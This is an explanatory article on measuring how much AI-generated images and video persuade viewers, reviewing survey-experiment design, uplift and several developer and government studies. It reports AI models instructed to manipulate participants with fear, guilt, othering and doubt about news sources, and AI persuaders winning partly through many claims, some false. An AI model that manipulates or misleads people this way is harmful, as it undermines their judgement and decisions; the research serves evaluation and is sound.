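# Measuring the Persuasive Power of AI-Generated Images and Video

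## What it means to measure persuasion

Persuasion is influence on what people believe or do that they could, in principle, resist. Advertisers, election campaigns and health services have long used pictures and film for it, and researchers in advertising, psychology and political science have developed ways to measure how well a given poster or clip persuades. Software can now produce such pictures and film from a written request, which raises the same question of how much its output changes what viewers believe or do. Most safety tests of AI persuasion concern written arguments and chat, so much of the methodology for images and video has to come from those older fields.

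An image or video generator is an AI model that turns instructions into pictures or footage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a typical recent model, which accepts text, images, audio and video, returns video with sound, and was trained partly on recordings paired with written captions. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that version 1.2 makes clips of three to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech. Users can alter a finished clip by describing the change, which Google recommends for making variants for different audiences. Some models make longer clips. MAGI-2 can generate up to 30 seconds, at half a yuan per second of footage, according to the Chinese trade report *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026). Still images are far more common, and people make 4 billion a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6*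 (2026). Google DeepMind's model card lists complex motion, accurate lettering and full consistency from one edit to the next as remaining weaknesses.

### Five outcomes

Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to build a flood wall. A group that wants the wall generates a 15-second clip of the high street under a metre and a half of water and posts it online. Someone in the group later says the clip "worked", which could mean at least five things.

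It could mean that people noticed the clip, as shown by their stopping to watch or recalling it the next day. It could mean that they liked it, finding it well made, moving or convincing. It could mean that they believed a camera recorded this flood, or that they believed the river could rise that high. These beliefs are separate, since a viewer may know the footage is synthetic and still come away thinking a flood more likely. It could also refer to people's attitude, meaning how favourably they regard the wall, or to their actions, such as voting for the wall, signing a petition or giving money.

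A good score on one measure of persuasion, such as noticing a clip, does not reliably predict a good score on another, such as voting. Nearly everyone might notice a frightening clip and hardly anyone like it. A resident might fully accept the flood risk but still oppose a flood wall because of its cost or its effect on the view. Another resident, who already rated the wall 95 out of 100, has almost no room to become more favourable, but might vote because the clip reminded them of the date.

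The most damaging mistake in measuring persuasion is to confuse liking a video with being persuaded by it. A researcher who asks viewers "how persuasive did you find this video?" gets their opinion of the video. That opinion may be useful, but viewers can rate a video about a flood wall as very persuasive without changing their views on the wall.

### The persuasive effect

The persuasive effect of a message is the average change in a belief, attitude or action that seeing the message causes, compared with not seeing it. For any one resident, let $Y(1)$ be their support for the wall after seeing the clip and $Y(0)$ their support without having seen it. The effect on that resident is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because the same person cannot both see and not see the clip.

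Random assignment gets round this for averages, though not for individuals. A researcher recruits a large number of people and lets chance decide who sees the clip. Because only chance separates the two groups, they will be alike on average in age, in politics, in how near they live to the river, and also in everything the researcher never thought to ask about. The average of the group without the clip then stands in for what the other group would have said without it:

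$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{average among those shown the clip} - \text{average among those not shown it}$$

When the researcher does this inside a questionnaire, the study is called a survey experiment. Suppose everyone rates their support for the wall from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). If the people who saw the clip average 54 and those who did not average 52, the persuasive effect is 2 points.

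The second group is needed because asking the same people before and after they see the clip would not separate its effect from that of other events. Suppose both groups had averaged 49 a week earlier, and it then rained heavily for days. Support rose by 5 points among those who saw the clip and by 3 among those who did not. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 5 points to the clip, including the 3 caused by the rain. Comparing people who happened to come across the clip with people who did not is also unreliable, because residents who click on flood videos were probably worried about floods already.

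Two cautions apply to the figure of 2 points. One is that very different patterns of individual change can produce it. Everyone may have moved up by 2. One person in ten may have moved by 20 while the rest stayed put. Or 60 per cent may have gone up by 10 and 40 per cent down by 10, in which case the clip has mostly divided the town. The other caution is that the groups are samples. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is

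$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{1000}+\frac{30^2}{1000}} \approx 1.3$$

and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 points. An effect of zero would be compatible with that result. With 5,000 people in each group the interval narrows to roughly 0.8 to 3.2.

The same subtraction works for actions, where the averages are proportions. If 12 per cent of those who saw the clip sign a petition and 10 per cent of the others do, the effect is 2 percentage points. Some researchers prefer an odds ratio, which expresses the same finding on another scale and makes it sound larger. For these figures, the odds ratio is (0.12/0.88) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 1.23.

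### Uplift

An effect of 2 points here means the difference between seeing the message and seeing no message. But without an AI generator, the group that wants the flood wall would still have campaigned, and might have hired someone with a camera. Anyone worried about AI in particular will want to know what the generator adds compared with that alternative.

So the researcher randomly assigns a third set of people to watch a human-made video arguing for the wall. They average 53, so the human-made video has a persuasive effect of 53 − 52 = 1 point, compared with 2 points for the generated clip. Uplift is the persuasive effect of generated content minus that of the best realistic alternative, which here is 2 − 1 = 1 point. If viewers of the human-made video had averaged 55, the uplift would have been −1. The generated clip would still have persuaded people, but less than the video the group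 could have made without AI.

The uplift is 54 − 53, or 1 point, so calculating it doesn't require the average of 52 among people who saw nothing. Leaving that group out to save money would still be a mistake. If they had averaged 56, both videos would have lowered support, and the uplift of 1 point would mean only that the generated video lowered it less.

The measured uplift depends largely on what counts as the "best realistic alternative". For a national party with an advertising agency, the alternative is a professional film, while for a resident with a laptop it may be a written post. If the post yields an average of 52.4, the uplift of the same clip is 1.6 points. Neither figure is correct in general, because they apply to different users. An evaluator can therefore make uplift look large by choosing a weak comparison, or make it vanish by choosing one that few real users could afford.

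Cost is also relevant. At the price 杨 gives for MAGI-2, 15 seconds of footage costs 7.5 yuan, around one US dollar. A generated clip that is no more persuasive per viewer than an agency's film could still matter a good deal if a thousand people who previously could not make such a clip now could.

The word can be confused with related terms. In AI safety, "uplift" usually means the extra help a model gives someone towards a harmful task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for example, discusses "novice uplift" in connection with dangerous biological substances. Advertising researchers usually use "lift" to mean the difference between people who saw an advertisement and people who did not. This is a persuasive effect, measured without comparison to a rival message.

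### Generator, pipeline and campaign

So far "the clip" has appeared from nowhere. How it came about determines what the 2 points are a measurement of.

In the simplest test, a researcher gives the generator a fixed instruction and uses the first result as the stimulus, meaning the image, video or text that participants see. This comes close to testing the generator alone, but no competent campaigner would work this way. A campaigner would ask a language model for several scripts, generate a handful of clips from each, discard those with obvious errors such as water flowing uphill, trim the best one and add a caption. A pipeline is the generator together with the people, language models and selection steps that turn its output into a finished message.

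Selection alone can create a gap between the average effect of a model's clips and the effect of the clip that gets used. If a generator produces ten clips, nine with an effect of 2 points and one with an effect of 3, a researcher who picks one at random will find an effect of 2.1 points on average. A pipeline that reliably identifies the best clip will achieve 3 points with the same model.

Commercial products blur the boundary because they now include part of the pipeline. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that can search the web, reason about a bare request and produce several images from it. It also has safeguards. According to OpenAI, classifiers screen the request before generation, and a separate model then checks any input pictures and the finished image. If those safeguards block a political picture, the tester learns about the safeguards but very little about how persuasive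 the picture would have been if someone had got past them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* restricts its safety findings to the "model and safeguard configurations evaluated". Reports of persuasion results also need to state the model and safeguard configuration tested, along with the instructions and the selection procedure.

A campaign also includes the choice of audience, the budget, the platform and the number of people who see the message. In the survey experiment, everyone in the relevant group saw the clip. Suppose that in the town it reaches only 5 per cent of voters. If they respond as the survey participants did, and nobody passes the message on, average support in the town rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. If the campaigners instead spend the same money on reaching undecided residents, among whom the effect is 6 points, the rise becomes 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, with no change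 to the clip or the model. In a real campaign, the effect also depends on how much of the clip people watch, how often they see it, and whether opponents of the wall release their own video.

A campaign's success or failure is poor evidence of how persuasive its image or video generator is, because the result can also depend on factors such as the quality of its mailing list. Campaign results matter most to someone who wants to know what happened in an election. A developer deciding whether to release a model will find tests of the generator and of plausible pipelines more useful, since the model and its safeguards are the parts a developer can change.

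### Persuasion and manipulation

The calculations above do not depend on how the clip persuades people. An honest video and a dishonest one can both have a 2-point effect, but most people would object more to the dishonest one, so researchers need a separate account of manipulation.

Google DeepMind uses the account of persuasion that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through threats and other "irresistible incentives", and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion can be rational, manipulative or a mixture of the two. AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy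 evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Manipulation includes deception, which plants false beliefs, but it can also involve no falsehood, as when someone's guilt is played on.

Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional and covert, and El-Sayed and colleagues quote one such definition. Their own definition of manipulative output requires neither intent nor covertness, which makes testing easier because nobody has to decide whether a video generator intends anything.

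They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the harm of having one's judgement bypassed by manipulation, whatever the result. Outcome harm is a harmful result, which rational persuasion can also cause. In their example, someone follows good arguments and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. DeepMind's summary for the public, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), separates the two less clearly. It contrasts a model that offers facts and improves your health with one that frightens you into a decision that damages it, so only the manipulative method has a bad result. In the underlying paper, either method can lead to a good or bad result.

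If engineers forecast a metre and a half of water on the high street and the flood clip shows that depth, it conveys a relevant fact, arguably better than the number would. If it shows three metres, it misrepresents the forecast. A clip with the correct depth and a screaming child in an upstairs window is harder to judge. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can be a proper part of sound reasoning, and fear of flooding is surely relevant to a vote on a flood wall. But they also count fearmongering as a manipulative strategy. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and mention a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

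Images and video make the line even harder to draw. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote about text, although they expect parts of their scheme to extend to realistic synthetic visuals. Readers can pick out and check the premises of a written argument, but a generated clip usually states none, and its realism alone suggests that somebody filmed a real event. The flood clip with the correct depth might therefore be fair with the caption "simulation" and deceptive without it.

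An effect of 2 points therefore doesn't show whether a clip manipulates anyone. Someone also has to check the clip for false content and for the kinds of pressure the definition covers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in DeepMind's tests of chat. It uses "efficacy" for how far a model succeeds in changing people and "propensity" for how often it uses manipulative means.

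## How AI developers test persuasion, and what they leave out

Akbulut and colleagues measured both efficacy and propensity in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's language models. Each experiment covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country. The experiments had 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The model communicated only in text, but a test of generated video could reuse much of the design and would have some of the same problems.

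### A chatbot against a set of cards

Participants in the policy experiment first rate a proposed policy from 0 to 100 and are then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group chats for at least five exchanges with a model that follows hidden instructions to persuade them of one side using listed manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call this explicit steering. The second group chats with a model that has the same hidden goal but is not instructed to manipulate and is forbidden to use misinformation or deceit (non-explicit steering). The third group turns over six information cards instead of chatting with a model.

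Everyone then rates the policy again. The researchers also ask them to sign a petition and to donate some of a bonus payment, which is three dollars for Americans, to a civic non-profit. Both support whichever side the participant now favors. The non-profit doesn't exist, and participants have to stay in the browser window so that they can't look it up. The researchers explain all this at the end.

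The other two subjects follow the same pattern. In finance, participants split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and can later stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they choose between two made-up supplements and can trade part of their bonus for a trial pack. In both subjects, they can also ask to consult a financial or health adviser.

The cards are one-sided, like the chatbot, and those in the matching comparison group argue for the same position. The results are therefore closer to uplift than to a persuasive effect, and without a group that saw nothing, they can't show how much the cards themselves persuaded people.

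Akbulut and colleagues then reduced each pair of ratings to a yes or a no. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. People who began on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 45 does not. The percentages below come from the published counts. Each cell gives the shares for the cards, non-explicit steering and explicit steering, in that order.

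| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Belief flipped | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Petition signed or advice requested | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Money given or staked | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The model did best in finance. Explicit steering raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 17 to 49 per cent (odds ratio 4.76, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21) and the share of people who staked money by 10 percentage points. In public policy, it changed beliefs less and raised petition signing by about 7 points, while the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the model had almost no advantage, except that explicit steering flipped more beliefs. With non-explicit steering, fewer people strengthened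 their beliefs than with the cards.

King tells the public that the model was least effective on health. This is true when the model is compared with the cards, but partly because the cards themselves differed. The health cards quoted enthusiastic or disappointed members of an invented focus group, while the finance cards summarised what analysts thought. Readers of the health cards strengthened their beliefs 58 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for the finance cards. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the model's 49 per cent on finance would have counted as a failure. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the cards may partly explain the result. They also note that participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to its instructions.

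### Three countries

Outcomes in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. The United States and the United Kingdom were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. (The paper's main text gives 9 of 14, but its full results contain only 12.) Indian participants were more likely than the others to sign, seek advice or give up money in the policy and health experiments, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on a policy and to donate.

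Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. They may well be right, but their tests are weak evidence for this because they pool the experimental groups and compare how often each outcome occurred in each country, without subtracting the rate among people who read the cards. If Indians sign more petitions whatever they have just read, the tests will show a difference between countries even if the model's advantage over the cards is the same in each. Comparing persuasion across countries requires estimating the effect in each country and then comparing those effects. Even that comparison would be harder to interpret here because the messages covered different policies in different countries, with farm subsidies among the Indian topics.

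### Manipulative wording and changed minds

To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model read every reply in the policy experiments and mark eight kinds of manipulative cue. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means setting an out-group apart and blaming or disparaging it. Under explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

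Manipulative replies were more than three times as common under explicit steering, but the two kinds of steering differed by at most about three percentage points on any policy outcome in the table, and none of the differences is distinguishable from chance. This is the main reason for saying that propensity did not predict efficacy. Manipulative instructions may still help in some cases, since explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, including a gap of 14 points in flipped beliefs on health. The researchers scored cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues explain those gaps.

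Results from individual conversations are also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the model's position, while othering and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of pairs they tested. The model may also appeal to guilt more often when a participant keeps disagreeing, which would make guilt look counterproductive even if it had no effect.

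The count of cues is subject to error. The judging model agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time on clear-cut examples, but matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen for its difficult cases. When the researchers replaced participants with a language model playing the part, the share of replies containing cues rose to 64.5 per cent under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. A developer who tested with simulated users to save money would have reported more than twice as much manipulation as occurred with real users.

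### Experts against AI

No one in DeepMind's experiments argued with another person, so the results don't show whether a skilled person could have done as well as the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports three experiments on political attitudes covering 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so this was not a developer's own test.

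Participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, then held a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader and rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not learn which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. This design measures both the persuasive effect and the uplift.

Ordinary paid volunteers moved people by 4.7 points relative to the control group. The best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000, but AI beat them by 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

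Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The coached debaters used more facts in their arguments, but their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

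The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it fits into a conversation. The slower version made about 12 and the full version about 37, and across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in attitudes. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter less. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. But the restriction cut both length and speed, so the experiment shows that at least one of them matters but doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

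In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

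This is strong evidence about text chat, but it supports very little about pictures or film. An AI that wins by making 37 claims over a quarter of an hour has an advantage that a 15-second clip of a flooded high street can't have, and the clip may have strengths that a conversation lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues name audio, video and face-to-face conversation as topics for future research.

### A voice test from 2024

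OpenAI had already tested the persuasiveness of one medium beyond text, GPT-4o's synthetic voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes the test. More than 3,800 people took part, all in American states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the test could not tip a close election. Participants either heard a recorded clip or held a spoken conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a person's. OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences shifted.

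The AI clips had 78 per cent of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of the human conversations, so uplift over a human speaker was negative in both formats.

Each percentage compares GPT-4o with a different human benchmark, so these figures don't show that it was more persuasive in clips than in conversation. For example, if a human clip shifted opinion by 2 points and a human conversation by 6, the AI clip would shift it by about 1.6 points and the AI conversation by 3.9. The percentages also don't show whether the underlying effects were large enough to matter.

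A week later, OpenAI surveyed opinions again and found an effect of 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI clips. The card's text gives neither the unit nor a margin of error for either figure. The results suggest that little of the effect remained, but they don't establish that the clips moved opinions in the opposite direction. After the second survey, participants heard recordings that argued for the opposing side, as a precaution against lasting influence.

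OpenAI set its risk thresholds before the test, and GPT-4o's voice rated as low risk while its text narrowly reached medium. The model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional writers' articles in three of twelve comparisons, but not on average. Two years later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported much stronger results for AI. Better models probably account for some of the difference, but the researchers also gave the AI a strategy that earlier work had identified as the most effective and compared it with live human opponents, so the two sets of figures can't be read as a trend. OpenAI's voice results describe one model from 2024 and are a poor guide to what a synthetic voice could do now.

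The half of the experiment that used recorded clips is the more useful precedent for a test of video. Like a generated film, a recorded clip is a fixed message that cannot respond to its listener, and OpenAI compared the clip with a human-made message in the same format.

### What developers' rules cover

When OpenAI ran the voice test, persuasion was one of four risk categories it had committed to track under the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated medium for persuasion and low in the other three, so its overall rating was medium.

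Eight months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three tracked categories, and persuasion was no longer among them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion by other means, including its written rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these requires measuring whether a message changed anyone's mind. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others voicing concern.

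OpenAI has since returned to the subject under the name harmful manipulation. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation under "Risk tiers", beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. This may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

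The European requirement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter says providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must judge each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques, for instance, applies only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer who counts only manipulative cues would therefore miss much of what the rules cover, and measuring only whether people changed their minds would not show whether the change did harm.

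Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its own threshold in September 2025. Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. A footnote defines "additional" harm as harm beyond a baseline without generative AI, so this is a standard of uplift. The definition sets no number for "substantially", so an odds ratio of 4.76 in an exercise with imaginary savings does not by itself show whether a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change considerably.

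### When the audience never meets the model

The threshold also requires the change to come about "over the course of interactions with the model". That describes a chatbot well. But if the campaigners for the flood wall generate their clip and 5,000 residents watch it, only the campaigners have interacted with the model, and they already supported the wall. Google DeepMind describes the wider risk as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. That description could include such a campaign, but the threshold, read literally, does not.

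The experiments are limited in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation by the model itself and excluded its use to make manipulative content for other people's campaigns. They also tested only text, and suggest extending the work to audio and video interactions. King says that DeepMind will next study how "audio, video, and image inputs" contribute to manipulation. Inputs are what a user gives a model, such as a live view of their face or a photograph of their home. A chatbot that could see its user's reactions might well persuade better, and that deserves study, but a study of such conversations would not show how a video made by the model affects someone who only watches it.

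Content filters, such as those in ChatGPT Images 2.0, do apply to generated pictures. Testers judge a filter by the share of forbidden requests it lets through and the share of harmless ones it blocks. Neither share measures how persuasive the permitted pictures are. A flood clip that shows the correct water depth and has a "simulation" caption might break no rules, whether it raises support for the wall by 2 points or has no effect.

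Parts of the chat tests would carry over easily to a generator. A researcher could reproduce the two kinds of steering by asking one pipeline for a clip in favour of the wall and another for a clip that frightens people into supporting it. The petition and the bonus payment need no change. Propensity is harder to adapt. Fear and othering have obvious visual forms, but another of the eight cues is making people doubt their own memory or perception, and it is difficult to see how a still image would do that without information about the viewer. Researchers would also have to count images or scenes instead of replies, and a judging model validated on written policy arguments would need to be validated again on pictures.

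## Designing a survey experiment for generated images and video

Researchers testing generated video need finished clips before the first respondent arrives, whereas a chat experiment produces new material in every conversation. They have to commission the clips, select them and choose something to compare them with, and those choices largely determine what the result can mean.

### Writing the brief

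The brief sets out what the message has to do. For the flood wall, it might specify a 15-second vertical video that argues for the wall to undecided residents, shows no more than the forecast metre and a half of water, carries the caption "simulation" and ends on the date of the vote. The generator's operator, the writer of the text version and the crew filming the human-made version should all get the same brief. If the operator gets three pages of research on local voters and the film crew gets one line, any difference in persuasion could come from the briefs rather than from how the messages were made.

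*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents a platform for conjoint studies, in which people judge profiles that differ in several attributes. It treats AI-generated pictures as sound study material if the base prompt is careful and someone reviews the output for quality. That review is harmless in a conjoint study, where the picture only has to show the right profile, but discarding weak pictures changes the result of a study that measures how persuasive a generator is.

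A single brief also covers only one topic. Google DeepMind's results for chat differed sharply between finance and health, so a study needs briefs on several unrelated subjects to support a general claim about a generator.

### Generating the clips and keeping count

Suppose the researcher sends the generator 100 requests based on the brief. The generator refuses 25, fails with an error on five and returns 70 clips. Reviewers discard 30 of those for obvious faults, and the researcher randomly selects 20 of the remaining 40. If the published report mentions only the 20, readers can't tell what they were sampled from.

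The refusals matter because they are unlikely to be random. If the generator mostly refused scripts with people trapped by the water, the clips it returned are milder than the brief allowed. Refusals also change the effect per request. If 70% of requests return a clip and each clip has an effect of 2 points, the average effect is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points per request for a user who gives up at the first refusal or error. Rewording the request until a clip comes back raises the average to 2 points, or more if the refused scripts were the strong ones.

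A researcher who expects AI video to be powerful may bias the result without noticing, by keeping the striking clips and discarding others. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, describes the selection of stimuli in psychology as "typically unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible". It helps to write the discard rule in advance and have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis apply it to both the AI-generated clips and the human-made films. The researcher should log the exact prompt, model version, settings and date for every request, and keep the rejected clips so that others can test them.

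### Choosing what to compare

Each comparison group answers a different question about the generated clip.

| What the comparison group sees | What the difference measures | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| No message about the wall | The persuasive effect | An unrelated video that happens to touch on rain or local taxes |
| The same claims as text | What pictures and sound add | Text with fewer facts than the clip |
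| The same text with a stock photograph | What a made-to-order picture adds, if the generated version is also a still with that text | A photograph of an obviously different town |
| A human-made version of the same brief | Uplift over human production | A budget or deadline that no real campaign would have |

A "no message" group usually watches a placebo video. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), it was an advertisement for car insurance. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed experiments that used a public service film on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. A placebo takes about as long to watch as the treatment video and causes similar people to drop out, including those whose phones won't play video. If the "no message" group went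 straight to the questions, only the treatment group would lose these people.

Without a text group, a researcher might credit the footage with an effect that came from the argument. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), for example, found that an AI-generated video about foreign policy shifted opinion no more than plain long text. Tests of images include a stock photograph for a similar reason, because any picture might make people stop and read.

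The human-made version is the hardest to get right. Twenty films by one crew would share a style and show only what that crew can do. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same problem in psychotherapy trials, where researchers who ignore differences between therapists can credit the therapy with results that came from a few good therapists. Several crews should therefore work from the brief.

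### Assigning people and asking the questions

The survey software first draws a source for each respondent (generator, film crews, text or placebo), then draws one item from that source, and it must record which item each respondent saw. The set of items should not change during the study. In 11 of the studies that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the testing company had added or removed an advertisement partway through, and the researchers discarded all the data collected after the change because they could no longer reconstruct each respondent's chance of seeing each advertisement.

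Asking about the wall before the clip as well as after makes the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in the final answers comes from opinions people already held. If the raw answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and the first and second answers have a correlation of $\rho$, adjusting for the first answer leaves a spread of

$$s = 30\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.87, the remaining spread is about 15 points. Halving the spread improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of respondents. Adjusting for age, party and similar characteristics also helps, but only if respondents are asked about them before the clip, because the clip can change any answer given afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues left such characteristics out of their 2018 analysis for this reason.

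After the clip, respondents should answer separate questions on belief, attitude and action, and only then rate the clip itself.

### One clip cannot stand for a generator

Suppose 1,000 people see one generated clip, another 1,000 see one human-made film, and the generated clip wins by 3 points. That is decent evidence about those two videos but very little evidence about the generator, because another clip from the same prompt might have lost. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, stress that using one example of each type can also confound the comparison itself, as well as limit how far the result generalises. If the generated clip has a frightened child in it and the film has a calm engineer, the 3-point gap may come from that difference in content rather than from how the videos were made.

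A simple model separates the two kinds of luck involved. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the support of respondent $i$ after watching video $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = a + b\,G_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $G_j$ is 1 for a generated video and 0 for a human-made one, so $a$ is the average for human-made videos and $b$ is the uplift. The term $u_j$ is how far that particular video's effect lies from the average for its source, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The term $e_{ij}$ is what remains of the difference between respondents, with standard deviation $s$. If each source supplies $k$ videos and $n$ respondents, and each person sees one video, averaging shrinks the first kind of variance to $\tau^2/k$ and the second to $s^2/n$. Both sources contribute, which gives the standard error of the uplift:

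$$SE^2 = 2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{s^2}{n}\right)$$

With $\tau$ = 2 points and $s$ = 15 points, the results are as follows.

| Videos per source | Respondents per source | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.73 |

With one video per source, adding nine thousand respondents on each side barely reduces the standard error, which can never fall below $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, or 2.8 points. The 3-point win is therefore only about one standard error from zero. Even with 20 videos per source, a tenfold increase in respondents only reduces the standard error from 0.92 to 0.67. Adding 80 videos per source achieves most of that reduction with no extra respondents.

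The usual analysis ignores $\tau$ and would give a standard error of 0.67 for the design in the first row. This mistake gets worse as the survey grows. If the two sources are equally persuasive on average, the analysis will give a "significant" difference 24 per cent of the time with 100 respondents per source, 65 per cent with 1,000 and 88 per cent with 10,000. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) shows more generally that the false positive rate can rise to 100 per cent as participants are added. Researchers can avoid this by treating videos as a sample in the analysis, as they already do with people.

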